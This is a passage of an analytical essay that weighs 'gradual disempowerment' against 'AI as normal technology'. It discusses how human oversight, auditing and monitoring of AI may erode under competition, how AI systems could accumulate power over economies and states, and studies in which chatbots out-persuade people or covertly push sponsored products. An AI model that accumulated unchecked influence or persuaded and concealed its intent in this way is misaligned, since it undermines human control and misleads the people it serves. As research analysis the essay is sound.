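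### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people may live well, even better than today, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks. When it is absolute, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People stay prosperous through investments or state payments, while most activity serves AI operations | AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
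| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins of a mostly AI-made culture | People can't follow the culture around them, or serve as a resource in its conflicts |
| State | Crime falls and services improve, while elections matter less and less | Laws become incomprehensible, and the state treats human decisions as a security risk |

"Gradual Disempowerment" cites many Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools and media have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach a wider audience, but their cultures remain marginal within the states where they live.

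Relative disempowerment is the more likely of the two and the harder to recognise, since growth figures and living standards could both look excellent. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct its resources towards its chosen ends. Davidson objects that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that it might be wise to hand decisions to AI systems that were truly aligned with human interests. The loss looks worse if it is permanent, because people who regretted handing over control could not take it back.

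### Where the influence goes

When most people lose influence over an institution, a small group may gain it, such as the owners of AI companies or the officials who command an automated police force. AI systems may gain it instead, as they make more of the decisions about investment, hiring and policy. Or nobody may gain it, because every firm and government is doing what it must to compete and none can change course alone.

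Narayanan and Kapoor mainly fear that power will go to a few people. Their phrase "the current path of capitalism" could also describe a process that nobody controls, but they don't develop the idea. Their main remedy is to spread power more widely among people.

Kulveit and colleagues add the other two destinations. AI systems can gain power without seeking it. If a trading system moves money faster than its owners can follow, it has much of their power in practice, even if the money is legally theirs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand or influence.

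Competition can have a similar effect without giving power to anyone. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Every company might then give up oversight, although most managers would have preferred to keep it. This is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because replacing any one manager would change little.

Which remedies could work depends on whether disempowerment leads to rule by a powerful clique or to competition that nobody steers. Citizens at least know whom to oppose if a clique rules, and breaking up large AI companies might help. A break-up could make unsteered competition worse by adding competitors, but few people would defend a race that nobody wants, so an agreement to end it might be easier to reach than the surrender of a ruling group.

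### The normal-technology account of future work

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain necessary because the work they do will change. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual labour. Machines then took over much of that labour, and factory workers now spend part of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will likewise consist of controlling AI.

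People will also spend more time on task specification, which means working out exactly what an AI system should do. Companies that outsource software development find that this is harder than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to work at the boundaries between AI systems, telling each what to do and checking its output. They use Karen Levy's account of truck driving as an example of a job that is hard to automate completely. Truckers also keep food at the right temperature, inspect the vehicle twice a day, guard the cargo, deal with customers and do the paperwork. Most of this work would remain for some time after software took over the motorway driving.

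Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on economic grounds that human labour need not be superfluous, even if AI one day does everything that people do now. Once firms automate a task, its price tends to fall, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, some of which don't exist today, so the set of valuable tasks keeps shifting.

Kulveit and colleagues think this pattern held because earlier machines were narrow. A calculator did the arithmetic, but people still decided which sums were worth doing. An AI system may be able to do both, and could then take over new tasks as quickly as they appear.

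The main dispute is whether people working with AI will keep an advantage over AI working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think they usually will, because people's main disadvantage is speed, which doesn't matter in most work. When speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and keep people in charge of the whole system. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If many more jobs turn out to be like chess, human controllers will add little to them.

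Wages may not give much warning of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A decade of good pay and plentiful jobs controlling AI would therefore be consistent with both gradual disempowerment and AI as normal technology.

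### Can oversight survive competition?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI is too error-prone to make business sense, but in the same essay they accept that, in at least one case, firms with more human control lose out to competitors. They reject the idea that a person should approve every AI decision, because this loses most of the benefit of automation. They write that the reviewer tends to become a rubber stamp, or the arrangement is "outcompeted by a less safe solution".

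The two statements are compatible if the market rewards control only up to a point. A firm will pay for checking until further checks cost more than the errors they would prevent. That may justify a lot of human work while AI makes many expensive errors, but less as AI becomes more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor say that there will always be a temptation to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, and that the risk of doing so will act as a natural check. But that check weakens as the risk to the firm falls. We can therefore expect firms to want AI that works, but they will only sometimes have a business reason to keep people in charge of it.

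Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in methods between full review and full delegation, chiefly auditing and monitoring. Auditing means assessing a system before release or at intervals afterwards. Monitoring means watching it as it runs, so that people can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. Both are much cheaper than full review, so they should be more likely to survive competition.

Suppose a firm's AI makes 10,000 purchasing decisions a day, and a person needs five minutes to check one properly. Reviewing them all would take more than 100 full-time staff. Auditing a random 1% would take about one, so a rival could save very little by doing without an auditor.

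The auditor will still miss rare faults for a long time. If a fault spoils one decision in 10,000, a 1% sample catches it after about 100 days on average, by which time it has spoiled about 100 decisions. If the firm grows a hundredfold and keeps one auditor, discovery still takes about 100 days, but the fault has by then spoiled about 10,000 decisions. A firm under competitive pressure may therefore keep its audit but grow too large for one auditor to check adequately.

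In monitoring, commercial pressure affects where firms set the threshold for an alarm. If the threshold is too low, staff get more warnings than they can handle, as when Epic's sepsis tool overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. If it is too high, people learn of problems too late. Every pause costs money, so a firm in a hurry has a reason to raise the threshold or disable the safeguard, much as Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake in their self-driving car. Regulators can require a minimum standard, and Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out that this has worked in many dangerous industries.

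Many of the newer techniques they list also rely on AI, such as language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, or simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. These techniques may well make AI safer, but they also reduce the number of people needed for control work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that human review of a government's AI systems, if it happens at all, may depend on still more AI.

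Auditing and monitoring work better against malfunction than against disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an audit as an assessment of how well a system fulfils its stated goals. An insurer's claims software could pass every such audit while the insurer had less and less reason to care about its customers.

### Why AI may not replace officials

Narayanan and Kapoor say little about how AI would change a government department. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a post in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell writes that the two, as computer scientists, don't have many specific arguments about AI's social consequences. Farrell and Shalizi try to supply some in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), and conclude that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

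They criticize the belief that officials mainly distort their leaders' orders and that AI would carry those orders out exactly. They think this kind of speculation helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the American federal administration. One of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026.

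Farrell and Shalizi argue that this misunderstands what officials do. Much of their work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. The Work Projects Administration, a Depression-era American job-creation agency, had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Software can maximise a score, but someone has to make the political choice of how much each goal counts towards it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom also argued that most coordination may happen through many small adjustments between officials, rather than from the top.

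They also emphasise that every large institution works with simplified summaries of the world, such as prices, census categories and growth figures. They see AI models as another kind of summary, one that inevitably loses information. Statistical models sacrifice accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. An official who meets an unusual case can rethink what a rule means, but a trained model applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with great confidence.

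AI would not end office politics either. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials found ways to improve the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the leaders relied on AI-written reports instead, officials would doctor the documents the AI reads.

This argument is persuasive as a warning to leaders who want perfectly obedient administration, but weaker as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues. Human officials have no formula for weighing incomparable goals either. They have the standing to make the choice and answer for it, which is a good reason for people to decide, but doesn't show that a state would stop functioning if they didn't. DOGE is an uncomfortable example for the argument because, on Farrell and Shalizi's own account, a government cut people whose judgement it needed, so an institution can evidently remove necessary people before it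 discovers that it needs them.

Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope and critics fear. They expect conflict to increase and become stranger. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grading system for grain let grain elevator owners profit at farmers' expense by mixing grades. The farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was cheating them. Citizens may have the same trouble describing what AI is doing to them. This comes close to relative disempowerment, although Farrell and Shalizi expect people to keep fighting over it.

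A government could keep all its officials and still stop serving the public. In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell contrasts the DOGE view that a bureaucracy should respond mainly to the people at the top with the view of reformers who want to give officials more freedom to respond to public needs.

### Objections from Cowen and Davidson

The economist Tyler Cowen criticised the paper early on, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He called it one of the smarter arguments of its kind but was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control, and why cheap AI wouldn't lead to a decentralised world with plenty of human owners. He argued that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals, though an individual would have almost no bargaining power if they did. He saw no real argument that AI systems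 would collude against humanity, and thought lasting checks and balances far more likely.

The point about collusion misses the paper's main argument, in which competition does the damage without any collusion. Decentralisation may even intensify that competition. The question about control is better, but implicit alignment is an answer to it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, economies have served people reasonably well because they needed people, even though no one was in control. The lone individual may be safe for the same reason, since laws and markets that suit millions of workers and customers also protect each of them.

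Davidson's objections are more detailed. He accepts that people would lose their wages, but argues that some would still own the AI systems and other capital, and could have AI invest the income for them. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people, and thinks this is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though developers have made AI do what people intend. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let everyone lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

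Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people would have to rely more on the state. A later reply on Kulveit's behalf explained that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. Kulveit also thinks that those few dozen people have less control than it seems, because leaders often serve their institution more than they control it. He argued that if a government's AI systems serve the institution, its leaders will end up rubber-stamping the systems' decisions, and if the systems serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals.

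A co-author suggested that some leaders might see disempowerment coming and accept it. They might take a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a century and then left everything to their AI, and others would have to make similar bargains to keep up. This seems plausible for some leaders, but the paper's argument depends on it being true of nearly all of them.

Both sides also cited the history of monarchy. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth, and that kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads. Kulveit noted that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, though he has very little say in it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I and Louis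 XVI were executed after trying to rule against their assemblies, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this.

The objection is historically sound, and it suggests that powerful people would resist disempowerment. But the kings lost to merchants, soldiers and taxpayers whom the state needed more than it needed a king, which is roughly what the theory of implicit alignment would predict. The theory gives less reason for optimism about a state that needs none of these groups.

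Davidson's last major objection is that a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, and that they will understand it better once it begins and have more capable AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that disempowerment damages the means people would use to respond, and they warn that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of their case and found it more convincing than he had expected, though he still worries more about a power grab by people or AI.

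### Necessary or only present?

The main disagreement between Kulveit's group and the normal-technology school is whether firms and states will continue to need people. The workers who Narayanan and Kapoor expect to control AI are needed if their organisation would work badly without them, but law or custom could also keep them in their posts when the work no longer depends on them.

A strike by the people who oversee a company's AI would show whether they have real bargaining power. They would have it if the company was in trouble within a week. If production continued and the company had only broken a rule requiring human oversight, their position would depend on whoever could change the rule. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such rules but regard them as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to get around it.

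The number of people needed also matters. A state that relies on a few thousand AI engineers has a reason to treat those engineers well, and oil states rely on skilled workers too. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI control will make up a growing share of human jobs, but that share could grow even if the total number of jobs fell. For their account to protect the public, control work would have to be spread among enough ordinary people that firms and governments would depend on their cooperation.

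Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would show where people are still involved, but not where they are needed. To find that out, researchers would have to study organisations that cut their human overseers and check whether errors rose, customers left and the organisations rehired the overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their account of future work if most of these organisations did just as well without overseers. If most had to rehire them even as AI grew much more capable, Kulveit and colleagues would lose the premise that the rest of their argument depends on.

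## Inequality: jobs, output and redistribution

Both schools expect AI to widen inequality. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say the most common harm they worry about is "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities", and they want governments to redistribute the gains. Structural-risk theorists doubt that governments will keep redistributing them once workers lose their bargaining power. By late 2026 there was some evidence on whether AI was making workers less necessary, but very little on how governments would treat workers if it did.

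### Call centres and new recruits

Call centres are a good place to look first for AI's effect on jobs, because a chatbot can do nearly the whole job. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reported that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier at the end of each of the latest eight quarters, and of no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, although other causes may have contributed. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who move on find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Even a modest fall matters in poorer countries, where call centres had been one of the most reliable routes into formal office work.

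The Philippines is a partial exception. J.C. Punongbayan points out in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that outsourcing employment there is still growing, although entry-level opportunities are a problem. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. Contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers that year, according to the industry association.

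AI may even be helping to move call centre work offshore. Economists interviewed by Fortune (2026) compared this effect to that of an early AI feature that translated eBay listings and raised international exports by 17.5%. If AI also makes it easier to sell labour across a language barrier, companies might replace some call centre staff in rich countries with cheaper staff abroad. Inequality could then narrow between countries for a while but widen within the rich ones.

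Evidence from whole economies is mixed. According to the Korean news story *New recruits and call centres are at risk* (Newsway, 2026), Goldman Sachs found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation. The pattern was clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States, and the slowdown was most visible in call centres and entry-level jobs. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on the American labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

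Call centre work is among the easiest jobs to automate, yet its global headcount has been falling by only about 2% a year, which fits slow diffusion fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also acknowledges substantial job losses among copywriters and translators.

### Much more code, a little more software

Programmers took up AI early and use it heavily, so a large effect on output should appear first in software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by each engineer's accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could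 compare each developer's output before and after adoption, and account for company-wide trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months.

At one company, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Much of that rise reflected company-wide changes, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of adoption's effect, one of which wasn't statistically significant. The pull requests also got larger, which counts against the possibility that engineers were splitting their work to hit a target. The researchers treat the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of the tools.

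More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The full range of AI tools raised commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, total use of newly launched apps in their first three months didn't rise.

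Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with illustrative weights, shows why this matters for inequality:

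$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $Y$ is finished software, $A$ is the code that AI supplies and $H$ is human effort. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Doubling the AI code raises finished output by only 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by no more than 26%. If each input earns what it adds at the margin, doubling the AI code raises the human share of income from 50% to 89%. People who are the bottleneck become more valuable as AI improves, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of future work.

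But firms have a strong incentive to remove an expensive bottleneck, and the company in the study by He and colleagues soon started to reduce its own, which was human code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, but this is a crude measure of quality that misses slower-to-appear problems.

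The bottleneck in the formula may therefore protect human workers only temporarily, while $H$ has to be human. If AI can supply both inputs, acceptable reviews as well as code, the high human share disappears. In April 2026 the company still needed its reviewers, but for less of the work than a year earlier.

### Who has gained so far

The software studies measure output, so they can't show whether developers earned more, but one does show more money going to AI tools. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is still much less than a developer's salary.

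The economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates AI's effect on the American economy, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that three quarters of this paid for imports, which don't add to American GDP, so he estimates that the construction boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He estimates that the construction boom and the stock market boom that accompanied it together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

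These figures measure the effect of spending on AI and leave out any gain from using it. Furman thinks such productivity gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Narayanan and Kapoor would expect small gains at an early stage of diffusion. The unemployment rate is also a poor guide to whether AI is making workers less necessary, because the boom in construction and share prices may be creating jobs that hide any losses.

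Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Share prices largely reflect expected future profits, so these gains to shareholders are evidence of who investors think will make money from AI, and those investors could be wrong.

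Labour's share of national income would be the most informative figure, but AI's effects on employment and productivity are both small, so AI is unlikely to have changed that share much. A large fall that lasted through several business cycles would be much stronger evidence for the structural-risk school than any of the effects seen so far in call centres.

### Slow change can still go a long way

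The 2026 evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of change, but the gradual disempowerment argument depends on where the change ends. If call centre employment kept falling by 2% a year, that would be slow diffusion by most standards, but half of the jobs would still be gone in about 34 years. In the wage model that Kulveit and colleagues use, pay even rises for years before it collapses.

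When factories slowly electrified, workers kept their bargaining power because the redesigned factories still needed large numbers of them, not because of the delay. Slow diffusion of AI would be reassuring about the long run if it came from bottlenecks that only people could ever clear. It is less reassuring if firms are slow merely because they haven't yet rebuilt their work around AI, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain the delay with electricity.

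Slow adoption of AI gives governments time to act and workers time to demand action while employers still need them. Choosing remedies is therefore more urgent than it might seem from the small effects so far.

### Can the state afford to compensate workers?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spread the benefits of AI more equally and to compensate people who lose out from automation. They propose stronger safety nets, which they expect would also reduce public anxiety about AI. They want governments to protect the foundations of democracy, including fair labour markets. They suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, both of which they think AI has already harmed. They also favour training workers and investing in other things that become more valuable as automation spreads.

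News publishers have mostly made poor deals with AI companies, partly because they can't bargain collectively. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest mandatory negotiations supervised by a regulator. This does more to answer the structural-risk school than a subsidy would, because publishers would gain some leverage of their own, though they would still depend on a regulator who wants to help them.

A lack of money need not prevent the state from compensating workers. In the table's invented example, the state taxes labour income at 30% and capital income (profits, rent and interest) at 20%. AI then doubles the economy's output, while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%.

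| Illustrative economy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Labour income | 60 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on labour (30%) | 18 | 12 |
| Tax on capital (20%) | 8 | 32 |
| Total tax revenue | 26 | 44 |
| Labour's part of tax revenue | 69% | 27% |

Workers' after-tax income falls by 14, from 42 to 28, while the state's revenue rises by 18. The state could therefore restore workers to their old income without raising any tax rate and have 4 left over.

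Fully compensating workers wouldn't stop inequality from growing. They would have 42 out of an output of 200, or 21% of the economy, compared with 42% before. Keeping them at 42% would take payments of 56, which is more than the state's total revenue. The tax on capital would have to rise from 20% to about 44%, even if the state spent no more than before on everything else. Owners of capital would presumably resist the increase, and they would have four times as much income to spend on opposing it.

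Meanwhile, the state would depend much less on workers. A general strike would threaten more than two thirds of its revenue in the first column but only about a quarter in the second. A government could afford to treat workers well in either case, but in the second it would lose less by treating them badly. Kulveit and colleagues' idea of implicit alignment implies that this weaker incentive matters as much as whether the government has the money.

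The example also assumes that the capital is somewhere the state can tax it. A call centre worker in Manila might lose a job to a chatbot owned by a company in California. The Philippine government would then be unable to tax most of the extra profit, and would have to pay for the safety net out of a smaller tax base.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments able to compensate people may well choose not to. In their account, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through votes or revolt. The first reason resembles implicit alignment. A state that no longer depended on its citizens' work for revenue would gain nothing from making that work more productive through schools, roads and fair courts. Some parents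 would still want human teachers, but the state would have no economic reason to fund the schools.

Drago and Laine expect the change to start inside large companies, with firms first ceasing to hire junior staff and then laying off progressively more senior people. The slowdown in entry-level jobs that Goldman Sachs reported is consistent with the first step. But Drago and Laine also wrote in April 2025 that most white-collar work was unlikely to survive and that this was a problem for today rather than for 2050. The small overall effects so far count against that urgency. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI also raised the output of engineers at nearly every level of seniority, so the benefits were not limited to senior staff.

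The argument takes its name from the resource curse, which Butterick also cites. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* summarises two decades of scholarship linking oil wealth to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slower growth. Drago and Laine think resource-rich states neglect their people partly because their income doesn't depend on an educated population. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers, and because it won't run out, so states would lack the reason oil producers have to develop other industries.

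Norway is a counterexample to this comparison, as it was to Butterick's. It had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine discuss it at length and also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand avoided the damage. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen institutions now. However, Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so the state has never been able to do without its people. Its example shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but that is easier than staying democratic once most people's work has lost its value.

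Oman fits the theory less well, because its government treated its people well without being democratic. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's government provided almost no public services, and infant mortality there was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

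So a government may look after people because it fears them, even if it needs little of their work. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives way out of fear can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much harder. The second reply is stronger. If it is right, AI would weaken both reasons Drago and Laine give for powerful organisations to care about ordinary people. But that reply depends on how well automated repression works, which the comparison with oil states can't show.

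Drago and Laine also suggest a warning sign, arguing that the curse is taking hold when a state's mix of revenue starts to look more like that of a resource-rich country. By their figures, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the tax example above, capital's share of revenue rises from 31% to 73%, close to the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. But Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, much the same share as Norway gets from oil, so the sign may show how much a government needs its people's taxes but is little help in predicting how it will treat them.

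Economic need is also only one of three reasons Drago and Laine give for states becoming more humane over the past few centuries. The others are Enlightenment moral and political ideas, and the wealth and technology that made it possible to help the poor. They accept that AI would greatly increase wealth and that its effect on ideas is hard to predict, so their pessimism depends on material incentives outweighing the other factors in the long run. In support, they cite the shift from scarce bronze weapons, which favoured a small warrior elite, to cheaper iron, which could arm many ordinary soldiers, after which power became less concentrated. Such examples make the claim plausible, but they come from societies that had no welfare state to defend.

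The disagreement about redistribution is therefore largely about timing. Safety nets and taxes on AI companies will be easiest to win while workers still produce most of the income and pay most of the tax. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies may work well if governments adopt them in the next decade or two, but if governments wait until the losses force them to act, the people asking for compensation may have much less bargaining power.

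## Democratic erosion: AI persuasion and the 2026 US elections

Compensation for lost jobs depends on voters asking for it and governments listening to them. AI could interfere with both by changing how people vote or by making it harder for governments to learn what people want. The public has worried mostly about AI changing how people vote. Narayanan and Kapoor include democratic backsliding in their list of systemic risks, but they doubt that AI will be exceptionally persuasive.

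### The prediction and its condition

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They think this will hold particularly when AI is compared with teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

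Their reason is that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance. They think people already perform close to that limit, which leaves AI little room to do better. The argument works for forecasting, since skill can't reveal a scandal that hasn't happened yet. It is less obvious for persuasion, and they give no measurement of the limit.

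The self-interest condition comes from a complaint about earlier safety tests. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, which, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people often do anyway. Such tests provide little evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. They also admit that the prediction is hard to make precise, because it isn't clear how far to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience.

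### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough test so far. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, and published their plans in advance. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

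AI moved opinion about 13 points further than the control chat did, and beat every group of people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

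The researchers tried to help the debaters perform at their best. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments.

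So skilled people were not close to the limit of how far text can change opinions, and the argument from irreducible error fails in this case. AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor regard speed as people's main disadvantage but expected it to matter in few real-world tasks, of which persuasion by text appears to be one.

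Their wording leaves some room for a defence. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, so each debater had to compose every message during the conversation. A team with a tool as simple as a library of prepared paragraphs might have closed much of the gap.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £820,000 for Save the Children, or to an AI about a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

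By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, this doesn't count as acting against self-interest. They had already rejected a £20 donation as a test, and here the stake was £1 that the researchers had just handed over. Donating it means giving up money, but many people are glad to help a children's charity. The result therefore doesn't refute the prediction as they framed it. The prediction is also hard to test, since few ethics boards would let researchers see whether a chatbot can talk people into a ruinous loan.

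An experiment on advice suggests that the AI's objective also matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person or having no discussion. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the groups. Hackenburg's AI had instructions to raise money and a strategy for doing so, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

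Shopping comes a little closer to testing self-interest, because the seller's and buyer's interests can conflict. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book to keep from a real catalogue. When a chatbot was free to push sponsored titles, 61.2% of people picked one, and only 17.9% detected the persuasion. Detection fell to 9.5% when the chatbot concealed its intent. But a sponsored book may still be a good one, and the experiment compared the chatbots with more ordinary advertising rather than with trained salespeople.

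The condition makes the prediction less reassuring for democracy. Voting for one candidate is no harder than voting for another, and campaigns are often about which candidate would serve the voter's interests. Elections could therefore be vulnerable even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, because AI could sway a great many votes without anyone knowingly acting against their own interest.

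The findings also bear on their hope that people will stay in control of AI, which they say is easier to justify if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. Someone who supervises an AI system by reading its reports is in a similar position, though a professional with records to check should do better than a participant in a 14-minute chat.

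### Getting people to listen

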